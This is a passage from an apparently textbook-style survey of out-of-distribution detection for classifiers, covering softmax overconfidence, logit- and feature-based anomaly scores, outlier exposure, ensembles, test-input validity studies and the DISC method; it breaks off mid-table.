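Developers add novelties to the model and discard OOD inputs, so the distinction between the two depends on the developers' plans as much as on the input. It works well for the survey, where the new insect could become the 55th class and the pebble could go back in the stream. But a laboratory that only needs the 54 classes might discard the insect, and one that wants to filter out pebbles automatically might keep pictures of them as training data. A detector that has only the image has no information about these plans. Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* but then use the two terms interchangeably, because methods for one problem often work for the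 other.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to defining OOD data merely as data from a different distribution, because people might then mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They propose four types instead: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, a badly lit photograph of a known stonefly would belong to the first type, and the mayfly and the pebble would both belong to the complement, which the known classes leave out. If so, these types help to separate the first row of the table from the other two, but not the mayfly from the pebble.

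Researchers also disagree about what a detector should look for. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and contrast earlier work on detecting new classes with recent work on detecting a model's failures. A classifier that must choose a label gets every input from a new class wrong, so a perfect failure detector would flag all of them. It would also flag ordinary stoneflies that the classifier mislabels, which a perfect detector of new classes would accept.

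### Why classifiers can be confident about these inputs

Softmax shares must add up to one, so some label always comes out as the most likely, but its share need not be large. If all 54 shares were equal, each would be about 1.9%, and a simple threshold would catch the input. The top share is often large, however, which requires a large difference between the logits, the numbers that go into the softmax.

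With two labels and a gap g between their logits, the larger share is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

With two labels, a gap of 2 between the logits gives a softmax confidence of 0.88. Multiplying both logits by 5 increases the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995, even though the ratio between the logits stays the same. Confidence also rises with 54 labels. If one logit is 2 higher than all the others, which are equal, its label gets a confidence of 0.12, but a gap of 10 raises this to 0.998.

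Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up an input can have this effect. A ReLU is a simple function, max(0, t), that many networks apply after each layer. It is linear on each side of zero, so a network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

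f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k

The proof follows an input x as someone multiplies it by a growing number α:

1. The points αx lie on a straight line that runs outward from the origin.
2. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them.
3. In that last region, the logit for label k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. The gap between two labels is therefore α times a fixed number, plus a constant.
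4. If one label has the largest value of v_k·x, its lead over every other label grows without limit as α increases, and its softmax share approaches 1.

If an input in the two-label example is already in its last region, with a gap of 2 and equal constants a₁ and a₂, multiplying it by 5 raises the gap to 10. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have the same vector v_k in the region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.

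Adjusting the softmax afterwards does not solve the problem. A common adjustment divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature. With T = 5, the gap of 10 returns to 2, but multiplying the input by another factor of 5 brings it back to 10. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change to the network's architecture can remove the effect.

They show that such a change is possible with an older kind of network, the radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bell curves centred on the training points. Far from these points, every curve is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K labels gets a probability of about 1/K.

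The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel brightness is bounded. It does not cover a network that first rescales every input to a fixed magnitude, since x and 5x would then produce the same output. It also does not explain high confidence on a photograph of a pebble taken in the same laboratory as the insects, because that photograph is no larger in magnitude than the others.

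To see how much the first limit matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by growing factors until ordinary classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images were invalid because some pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. But when they cut those pixels back to the allowed range, the digit classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.9%.

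Several years earlier, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to search for images that a network would classify with high confidence. They found images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, including static labelled as a lion. Because they searched for these images, their result shows that such images exist and are easy to find, but not how often a camera would produce one.

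### Training a classifier to be unsure

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence by training classifiers on noise as well as real images. They penalised the classifier for favouring any label on a noise image, so the penalty was lowest when every label had equal probability. In a stricter version, they first altered each noise image slightly to make the classifier as confident as possible, then applied the penalty to the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, which would be 0.100 if every label had equal probability.

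| Images | Ordinary training | Trained with noise | Trained with altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects and animals) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The classifiers made about as many errors on CIFAR-10 as before. The results on noise are unsurprising because the test noise came from the same process as the training noise. The drop for house numbers is more informative because neither method had used any house numbers in training. But confidence on CIFAR-100 hardly changed. Its images show objects and animals similar to those in CIFAR-10, so learning to be unsure about noise apparently did not carry over to them. This suggests that training with noise would help little with new species in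 the insect survey, although nobody tested it there.

Even the stricter method did not remove the effect that the theorem describes. The CIFAR-10 classifier still reached 99.9% confidence on scaled noise, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Among the images cut back to the allowed range, the share with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

High confidence on new classes probably comes more from what the classifier learned to use as evidence. Ahmed and Courville imagine training and test data that contain only one furry animal. A classifier could identify it from the texture of its fur and ignore its shape. It would do well on the test but give the same label to any other furry animal. A density model would not necessarily do better, because these models can assign higher density to out-of-distribution images than to their own training images.

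### How software testers decide whether an input is valid

Software engineers dealt with inputs outside a program's problem space long before neural networks. A function that computes square roots of positive numbers can check for a negative number and report an error. Riccio and Tonella describe this check, called a precondition, in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). A neural network has no such check and accepts any input of the right shape.

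This matters for test generators, programs that create new inputs to find a classifier's mistakes. If a generator produces an image that shows nothing, the classifier's answer is little evidence of how good the classifier is. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the input domain. The image does not have to be realistic, so a heavily edited picture of a dog is valid as long as people can still recognise the animal. The definition does not settle the dispute about new classes, because it does not specify whether the domain of an animal classifier includes animals outside its list of classes.

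The study tested five generators on three classifiers: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for house numbers (SVHN), and one for the thousand categories of ImageNet-1K. Some generators changed the pixels of existing images. Others altered the hidden variables of a generative model, and one redrew digits by moving the control points of their outlines. Each generator produced 100 images per digit task, and all but the one that redrew digits also produced 20 for ImageNet. The classifier labelled all of these images differently from the image or category the generator started with.

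Two automated validators then checked the images. Both use a variational autoencoder, trained on the classifier's own training data, that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is expected to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. One validator, DAIV, uses the threshold that best separates the training images from a chosen set of anomalies. The other, SelfOracle, needs no anomalies. It fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on normal images and sets the threshold to give the false-alarm rate that the tester selects, which was 0.01% in this study.

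Riccio and Tonella also recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or said that the image did not belong to the domain. ImageNet's thousand classes were too many to offer as options, so one of the choices was "another real-world object", which does not separate ImageNet's other classes from objects outside ImageNet. The researchers discarded the images on which the two people disagreed about validity.

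The automated validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human judges 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But the judges considered most of the images valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged over the three tasks. The number of invalid images caught is a better measure. Of the 95 images the judges rejected, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29.

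Even those figures overstate how well the validators detect invalid inputs. All of SelfOracle's 29 correct rejections, and 30 of DAIV's 40, were house numbers from the generator that redraws outlines. This generator makes black-and-white images, which look very different from the colour photographs in the training set. The validators rejected nearly all of them, including 46 that the human judges could read.

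The opposite mistake occurred on ImageNet, where both validators accepted every image. The judges agreed on only 10 of the 20 images from one generator, Sinvad, and rejected 4 of those 10 because the images showed no real object. Riccio and Tonella describe such images as an incoherent patchwork. The training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder learned to reconstruct almost any local detail, whether or not the details formed an object.

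Riccio and Tonella conclude that people judge whether an image belongs to the domain by its meaning, while the validators check whether it resembles the training data. The difference is especially clear in MNIST, whose handwritten digits have a completely black background. One generator, DeepXplore, often added some grey to that background. The judges agreed on 93 of its images and considered 75 of them valid. The validator DAIV rejected 65 of those 75 and accepted all 18 that the judges found invalid, so its decisions on these images were worse than random guesses.

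A valid image can also mislead the tester. Generators are usually built on the assumption that small changes leave the right label unchanged, so they count any different answer as a mistake. For house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their original label on average, and only 9% of Sinvad's did. In one case, Sinvad turned a 5 into an image that people read as a 1. A classifier that answered "1" would have been right, but the generator would have recorded a failure.

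Human judgement does not always give a clear answer either. The two judges disagreed about the validity of roughly 27% of the generated house numbers, compared with about 4% of the handwritten digits. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the house-number images were hard to recognise because of their low resolution. Discarding the disputed images made the comparison with the validators cleaner, but a deployed system would still have to accept or reject them.

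## What detectors built on a classifier measure

The validators that Riccio and Tonella tested were separate models that had to learn what normal images look like. Many detectors instead reuse the classifier being checked, often without retraining it. The classifier's second-to-last layer computes a list of numbers called features, and its last layer combines them into logits, one per label. A detector can compute its score from the features or the logits.

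### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the largest softmax share, or maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = max p_k, where p_k is the share of label k

A low MSP counts as a sign of an anomaly. The shares depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits:

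E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

Here a higher value counts as more anomalous.

| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| (2, −2, −3) | 0.976 | −2.02 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 0.498 | −5.70 |

Subtracting 3 from each logit in the first row gives the second row, so the MSP is the same for both. The second input is more anomalous by energy because the evidence for every label is weaker. The third row could come from a photograph of two objects, each with its own label. Its MSP is low, but it is the most normal of the three by energy.

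The size of the energy equals the largest logit minus log(MSP). When the classifier is confident, log(MSP) is close to zero, so the energy is almost the same as the largest logit with its sign reversed. Some detectors use the largest logit alone. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that this score often performs about as well as MSP on CIFAR-10 but can do much better on ImageNet. This is probably because many of ImageNet's thousand labels are similar, so ordinary images often resemble the third row.

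The energy depends on the level of the logits, which the usual training loss, cross-entropy, does not directly control because it depends only on the softmax shares. Familiar inputs tend to have larger logits, but the loss does not guarantee this.

Other detectors change the features before they compute the energy. Gao and colleagues describe one, ReAct, which lowers every feature above a cut-off to the cut-off, because a few extremely high features can make a classifier overconfident about an OOD input. If a feature of 30 has a weight of 1 in a label's logit, a cut-off of 5 reduces its contribution from 30 to 5. Gao and colleagues propose TSRE, which gives each feature its own range and shifts the range if the feature's distribution is lopsided.

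### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features h lie from the nearest class average μ_c:

M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class averages. Dividing by it makes a deviation count more in directions where normal inputs vary little. Suppose a class averages 0 on two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input at (10, 0) gets a distance of 10²/100 = 1, and an input at (0, 5) gets 5²/1 = 25, although the second is closer to the average in straight-line distance.

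The nearest-neighbour score uses individual training examples instead of averages. It is the distance from h to the k-th closest feature vector in the training set:

D_k(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

The two scores can disagree completely. If the training inputs of a class have a single feature with values 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the class average is 5. An input at 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the most normal value possible. But its second-nearest neighbour is 3 away, while every training input has its second-nearest neighbour at most 2 away.

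A class with two clusters like this needs more than one average. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents each class by several typical points, called prototypes. During training, the method splits a prototype whose examples are too spread out and removes one that lies too close to another class.

Mahalanobis distance also works much better with some classifiers than with others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein connect this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the assumption that features follow a bell curve around each class average. Dividing each vector by its length reduces the problem.

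### Label uncertainty and unusual features

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Li and colleagues argue that all of these scores measure the wrong thing. Logits measure how uncertain the label is, and features measure how unusual the classifier's internal description of the input is, but neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution. The researchers see no easy fix, because a classifier only has to learn what separates its own classes from each other.

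In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy, and they then tested it on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) could not separate dogs from trucks either.

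Normal inputs can also have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so more than one label is right. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's standard thousand. Logit-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In principle, an image with two objects can score as very normal by its energy, as in the third row above, but using the energy helped little in this comparison.

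They also tested 14 pretrained models on three sets of outside images: ImageNet-OOD, close-up textures and iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for MSP and more than 60% for the largest logit, the energy and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. These scores did better than chance (95%) but still failed to flag most outside images. On striped textures, they did about as well as random guessing.

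Results vary widely around the averages. The table gives FPR@95 for two of the models, a standard ResNet-50 and the much larger ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which learned its features from 142 million images.

| Model | Outside images | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |
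| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |

With ResNet-50, the largest logit is better than MSP at detecting textures but slightly worse at detecting new classes. The larger model is better in every comparison, but even at its best it accepts a third of the textures.

The results for language are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. FPR@95 was at least 95% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so every pair still has a right answer in the classifier's task. Accepting these inputs is a mistake only if the reference is the training distribution. QNLI is a better test of the critique because it has a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. FPR@95 on QNLI was between 83% and 88%.

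### What the features contain

Features can still be useful for detection when one score based on them performs poorly. Li and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both normal and outside images and tested whether it could separate new ones. No real detector has the advantage of training on both. They tested features from four ImageNet classifiers against the same three outside sets.

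Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet images from those in the harder outside datasets. The paper calls the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, an irreducible error because the two kinds of image have indistinguishable features, so no feature-based score could do better.

That claim is a little too strong, because their oracle is linear. Suppose normal inputs have a feature value of −3 or 3, equally often, and outside inputs have a value of 0. A linear classifier gets an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly. Networks compute hundreds or thousands of features, which gives a linear classifier many ways to separate the images, so the oracle's error is probably a useful estimate, though not a strict limit.

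The rest of the gap comes largely from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only 32 to 256 of the directions in which the combined normal and outside features varied most. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer (ViT) classifiers, the increase accounted for almost all of the difference between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. However, directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made one of these models worse at detecting textures and wildlife.

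Knowing which directions matter requires knowing which anomalies to expect, so this part of the critique applies to any detector that learns only from normal data. The dog pictures raise a different problem, which is specific to classifiers. They clearly show dogs, but training did not require the network to keep the information that distinguishes dogs from cats.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, explains how the Mahalanobis distance can make irrelevant features worse. If outside inputs differ from the normal average by Δ on average, the distance between the two averages is

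Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ = Σᵢ (Δ·vᵢ)² / λᵢ

where the vᵢ are the directions of variation and the λᵢ are the variances of normal inputs along them. The division magnifies differences in directions with tiny variances. If those directions contain no useful signal, it magnifies noise. In tests on another kind of feature vector, which recorded how a classifier's output changed when parts of the network were switched off, between 9% and 27% of the distance came from directions with at most 0.5% of the signal. Moving the covariance towards one that treats all directions equally usually improved detection, by up to 0.08 in AUROC. This may also explain why Li and colleagues' density model got better at detecting new classes as its covariance fitted the normal features worse.

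Developers can remove some irrelevant directions without outside data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which the features of normal training data varied most, then recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. With convolutional networks, an older architecture than ViT, this improved the results in 50 of 64 comparisons. The Mahalanobis distance was still not among the best scores for those networks, but the improvement shows that some of the error from irrelevant features is avoidable.

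### Training with outliers

If a classifier is too confident about outside inputs, developers can train it to be less so. Outlier exposure adds a second set of images, the outliers, and penalises the classifier for favouring any label on them:

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over normal examples + α × average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers

CE is the cross-entropy, u gives each of the K labels a probability of 1/K, and α sets the weight of the penalty. For a single outlier, the second cross-entropy is −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′). With two labels, it is 0.69 when the predicted probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 2.31 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

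Hein and colleagues did much the same with random noise, which barely affected confidence on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues used real photographs from the TIN-597 dataset when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5. Detection improved on most outside datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so different from the photographs.

The improvement came with a drop in the classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. The shifted images showed familiar classes but came from two other collections or had distortions such as noise, blur, frost and fog. These are unrepresented inputs with correct labels, and training the classifier to be unsure about a wide range of photographs seems to have made it worse at recognising them. Hein and colleagues saw no comparable loss on ordinary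 CIFAR-10 images when they trained with noise, so the loss depends on the outliers. Li and colleagues tested only one small network with one set of outliers, so other combinations may lose less accuracy.

Another approach adds an "unknown" class to the labels. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The "not a moth" class in the camera traps has the same limit. An extra class works best when developers know roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect, as they do for an insect trap. Li and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs keep changing.

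### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

A single classifier gives one set of softmax shares, but many different classifiers may fit the same training data. An ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their shares. A Bayesian method does something similar with a probability distribution over the network's parameters. Both make it possible to divide the uncertainty about a label into two parts:

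H(average shares) = average H(shares) + I

H is the entropy, and I measures how much the classifiers disagree. Suppose there are two labels and two classifiers. If both classifiers give each label a share of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and none of it comes from disagreement. If one is certain of the first label and the other is certain of the second, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement. Researchers call the part that comes from disagreement epistemic uncertainty, because more data could reduce it, and they call the rest aleatoric uncertainty. An ambiguous photograph should produce aleatoric uncertainty and an unfamiliar one should produce epistemic uncertainty, so a detector that uses epistemic uncertainty might avoid the mistakes that MSP makes on images with several objects.

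Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty still concerns labels, and that it shrinks with more normal data. With unlimited normal data, the parameters would be known exactly and the disagreement would vanish, but out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer on features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary classifier.

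This argument works best when enough data would determine every parameter, as with a single layer on top of fixed features. A deep network may have many parameter settings that give the same outputs on all normal inputs but different outputs elsewhere, so separately trained networks could keep disagreeing about outside inputs no matter how much normal data they had. Choi and colleagues' five density models, for example, disagreed more about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. An ensemble would still fail on the dogs if every member learned to ignore what separates dogs from cats.

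*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops a network that can assign belief to a set of labels, such as "cat or dog", without dividing that belief between the individual labels. The thesis reports better OOD detection than traditional approaches, including in tests of CIFAR-10 classifiers on images of house numbers and scene photographs. Both image sets are very different from CIFAR-10, so the results are weak evidence of how well the network detects classes that closely resemble the training classes.

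### Larger models and more training data

A classifier that has learned to separate many classes should have more features that also distinguish new ones. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting out-of-distribution images with MSP. Above about 75% ImageNet accuracy, results on ImageNet-OOD varied more, and the choice of pretraining data became important.

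AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with thousands of additional classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from that collection, so those models had already trained on the classes meant to be unknown. Whether this makes the test unfair depends on the reference distribution. A developer who wants to reject anything outside the thousand labels can reasonably use such a model, but the result is weak evidence of how well it detects classes that are new to it.

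In a separate comparison of 12 models, the oracle still made errors with the largest, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, falling short by more than 5 percentage points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical scores did worse. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn the missing distinctions extremely slowly as they are scaled up. Even so, a larger model can help substantially in practice. With MSP, the larger model in the table above accepted a share of ImageNet-OOD images about 21 percentage points lower than ResNet-50 did.

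### What newer detectors achieve

Some detectors have improved despite the critique. Gao and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for TSRE on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, as do Peng and colleagues for their prototypes on CIFAR-100. In *OOD Detection with Relative Angles*, Demirel, Fumero and Locatello count nearest-neighbour distances among the leading methods and propose a score based on angles between features instead. Gao and colleagues tested mostly on scenes, textures and wildlife, so their results do not show whether clipping features helps detect dogs among cats.

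The best evidence that the simpler scores can work comes from Balachandran, an independent researcher who largely agrees with Li and colleagues. He deleted one class at a time from a document classifier's training data, retrained the classifier and tested whether scores based on its features could detect the missing class. He repeated the test with a text classifier for newsgroup posts. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

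| Missing class | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Memos | 0.937 | 0.924 |
| Résumés | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Forms | 0.914 | 0.902 |
| Scientific documents | 0.862 | 0.849 |
| Posts about Mac hardware | 0.514 | 0.571 |

The document classifier was not trained on the missing class, yet its features separated that class fairly well from the others. For the posts about Mac hardware, however, both scores were close to chance, even though an oracle trained on the same features reached about 0.91. The features contained the distinction, but normal data alone was not enough to find the direction that separated the posts. Balachandran also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the pair on which the Glow model's density failed badly.

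These results weaken the claim that using a classifier for detection is inherently flawed. A score can measure the wrong quantity and still be useful if that quantity usually differs for outside inputs. But in practice, a developer still cannot know whether the next new class will resemble the memos or the Mac posts.

Choosing the right score is also difficult. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on outside sets at different distances from the training data. Scores based on softmax shares were best at finding the classifier's mistakes on normal images, as expected from a measure of label uncertainty. For convolutional networks, the energy and the largest logit did best on nearby outside sets, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on distant ones. For ViT models, the best scores were those that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct an input's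 features. On ImageNet, Müller and Hein's version of the Mahalanobis distance was the best score more often than any other, but in only 34% of comparisons, while the original was best in 6%.

They also tried to predict which scores would suit a classifier from the geometry of its training features, without any outside data. The method gave each network a shortlist of about eight scores. The gap between the best score on the list and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single score. A list of eight has an advantage over one score, but the shortlist also beat random lists of the same size. The method worked between two similar families of convolutional network, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViT models, random lists did about as well. A developer would still have to choose one of the eight.

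### Which inputs each score misses

All four main scores can miss an input outside the problem space if the classifier gives it the features of a known class, since the logits are computed from the same features. This is likely to happen with an unlisted stonefly that looks like a listed one. The scores also tend to raise false alarms on unrepresented inputs, as MSP, the energy and the Mahalanobis distance did on the clear VizWiz photographs in Kaur and colleagues' tests.

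Among unrepresented inputs, MSP tends to flag those that fall between two labels, such as a speed limit sign half covered by snow that could read 30 or 80. It misses those that the classifier confidently mislabels, such as the striped textures.

The energy also misses outside inputs with strong evidence for a label, but it can catch those with weak evidence for every label, like the second set of logits in the first table. For the same reason, it can flag a valid but faint input. A traffic sign in fog might produce the same logits, and the classifier might still label it correctly.

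The Mahalanobis distance catches inputs with unusual features even when the classifier is confident in its label. It misses out-of-distribution inputs whose features lie near a class average, such as the dogs among the cats, and those that fall between two clusters of one class. Whether it flags a stop sign in snow depends on how much the snow changes the features. Developers want a classifier to ignore the weather, and the better it does so, the closer the features will be to those of an ordinary stop sign. If they are close enough, the detector will accept the image, which is a failure only if the developer wanted it to detect the snow.

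A detector that uses nearest-neighbour distance can accept a rare kind of input if the training set contains enough similar examples. Suppose it contains five photographs of the rare European sign, whose features are close together and far from those of other signs. With k = 5, a new photograph of that sign has a short distance and passes. With k = 50, at least 45 of its nearest neighbours show other signs, so the distance is long and the detector flags it. If the classifier has instead learned to treat the rare sign as a common one that looks similar, their features overlap and the detector accepts the photograph at either setting, even though the classifier's answer is wrong.

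## Telling the two kinds of input apart, and what to do with each

A rare valid input and a foreign one can differ from the training data by the same amount, so a detector can give them the same score. In the invented scores for the traffic-sign detector, the rare European sign got 0.60, between the Chinese direction sign at 0.55 and the kitchen at 0.80. No single threshold separates the rare sign from the other two. In principle, a practical way to distinguish rare valid inputs from foreign ones is to check whether more examples could be collected and correctly labeled. The carmaker could do this for the rare sign but not for the kitchen, because no label would be right.

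This test is hard to apply to some inputs. A badly blurred stop sign has a correct label, but nobody can determine it from that picture, so the remedy is a better picture. A new European warning sign has no label until the carmaker adds one. A Chinese stop sign fits the label "stop" and is outside the problem space only because of the classifier's intended use. The test also requires a person who knows what the image shows and what the classifier is for. A detector that has to decide in a fraction of a second needs a substitute for that knowledge.

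### What a single score hides

Zhang and colleagues proved that no score can detect every anomaly. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri and colleagues extend the proof to show that at least two different kinds of anomaly can produce exactly the same distribution of scores as normal inputs.

For example, the density score for the healthy sensor from earlier ignores the sign of a reading. Suppose two faults leave the size of each reading unchanged, but one makes two-thirds of the readings positive and the other makes two-thirds negative. The scores then have the same distribution for both faults and for the healthy sensor, so we cannot tell from them whether a fault occurred or which one it was.

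The proof groups together all inputs with the same score, splits each group in two and moves some probability from one part to the other. The same argument works if the score is a list of a hundred statistics, provided that different inputs can produce the same list. Using more statistics therefore reduces the number of blind spots but doesn't eliminate them.

A more common problem in practice is that a detector detects two types of anomaly but cannot distinguish them. Jaziri and colleagues scored several types of unusual image with detectors built on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Mirrored and slightly altered images scored closer to normal than butterflies and handwritten digits did, so the scores contained some information about the type, but the ranges overlapped heavily.

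### Several statistics from one diffusion model

Different measurements can reveal different changes. An adversarial image, altered slightly to fool a classifier, looks almost normal pixel by pixel but changes the classifier's features a great deal. A few black pixels can do the reverse. Jaziri and colleagues therefore built DISC, a method that describes each input by many numbers instead of one. It uses a diffusion model trained on normal data and works as follows for images:

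1. Add random noise to the image at several strengths. They used 20 noise levels for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise at each level.
3. Compare the images before and after denoising, using several measures.
4. Join all the results into one list.

If x_σ is the image with noise of strength σ and D_σ is the denoiser for that strength, measure m contributes

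φ_σ^(m)(x) = d^(m)(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ))

The measures include the average squared difference between pixels, the similarity of local structure, and a perceptual distance computed from another network's features. Others compare textures and frequencies, or test how stable the denoiser's internal features are. With six measures at ten noise levels, for example, each image gets 60 numbers.

To detect anomalies, the researchers fitted an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, to the lists from normal images. To identify the type of anomaly, they trained a small network on labelled examples of each type. They also tried sorting the lists into groups without labels. For CIFAR-10, the types were adversarial images, mirrored images, images with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, they were difficult photographs of familiar classes (ImageNet-A), photographs of other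 classes (ImageNet-O), damaged photographs (ImageNet-C), CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits. The percentages in the table show how often the trained network identified the right type.

| Method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: type identified | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: type identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.819 | 43% | 0.506 | 23% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 50% | 0.640 | 19% |
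| All the older scores together | – | 71% | – | 34% |
| DISC | 0.826 | 71% | 0.740 | 62% |

Random guessing among five types would be right about 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, DISC identified types no better than a list of the older scores did, which suggests that the gain there came from using several statistics, not from the diffusion model. On ImageNet, DISC did much better than that list. Removing any one group of measures lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so each group seems to contribute a little.

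These accuracies count two kinds of mistake equally. Mistaking a mirrored cat for a cat with a black patch is harmless because both are cats, but mistaking a partly covered cat for a butterfly could lead a system to discard a valid input. The accuracies therefore do not measure how well DISC separates inputs that have a right label from those that do not.

The hardest comparison is between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, because only the pictures in ImageNet-A have a correct label among the model's classes. When Jaziri and colleagues plotted the combined older scores, these two sets largely overlapped with each other and with ordinary ImageNet photographs. DISC's AUROC was 0.607 for ImageNet-A and 0.658 for ImageNet-O, compared with 0.989 for handwritten digits. Its success at identifying types of input may therefore depend heavily on the sets that look least like photographs of everyday objects.

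Identifying types also requires knowing them in advance. If the network that learned the five types receives static from a broken camera, it has to classify the static as one of the five. Grouping the lists without labels identified 51% of the CIFAR-10 examples and 48% of the ImageNet ones. But the researchers still had to specify the number of groups, and someone would have to inspect each group to decide what it contained. DISC is also slower than the older scores because it runs the denoiser many times for each input.

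### Written limits

Some of the missing knowledge is easier to get from outside the image. A car's position shows whether it is in Europe, and a rain sensor measures the weather more directly than a network that infers it from blurry pictures. Developers can set limits on conditions such as rain and wind speed in the operational design domain (ODD), as Hodge and colleagues recommend, and check these limits while the system runs. Separate sensors can also check several of the restrictions in EASA's definition of an ODD.

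The table combines two such rules with the image detector, using the earlier threshold of 0.50. The results for the downpour and the new warning sign are assumptions.

| Input | Car is in Europe | Rain is below the limit | Image score is below 0.50 |
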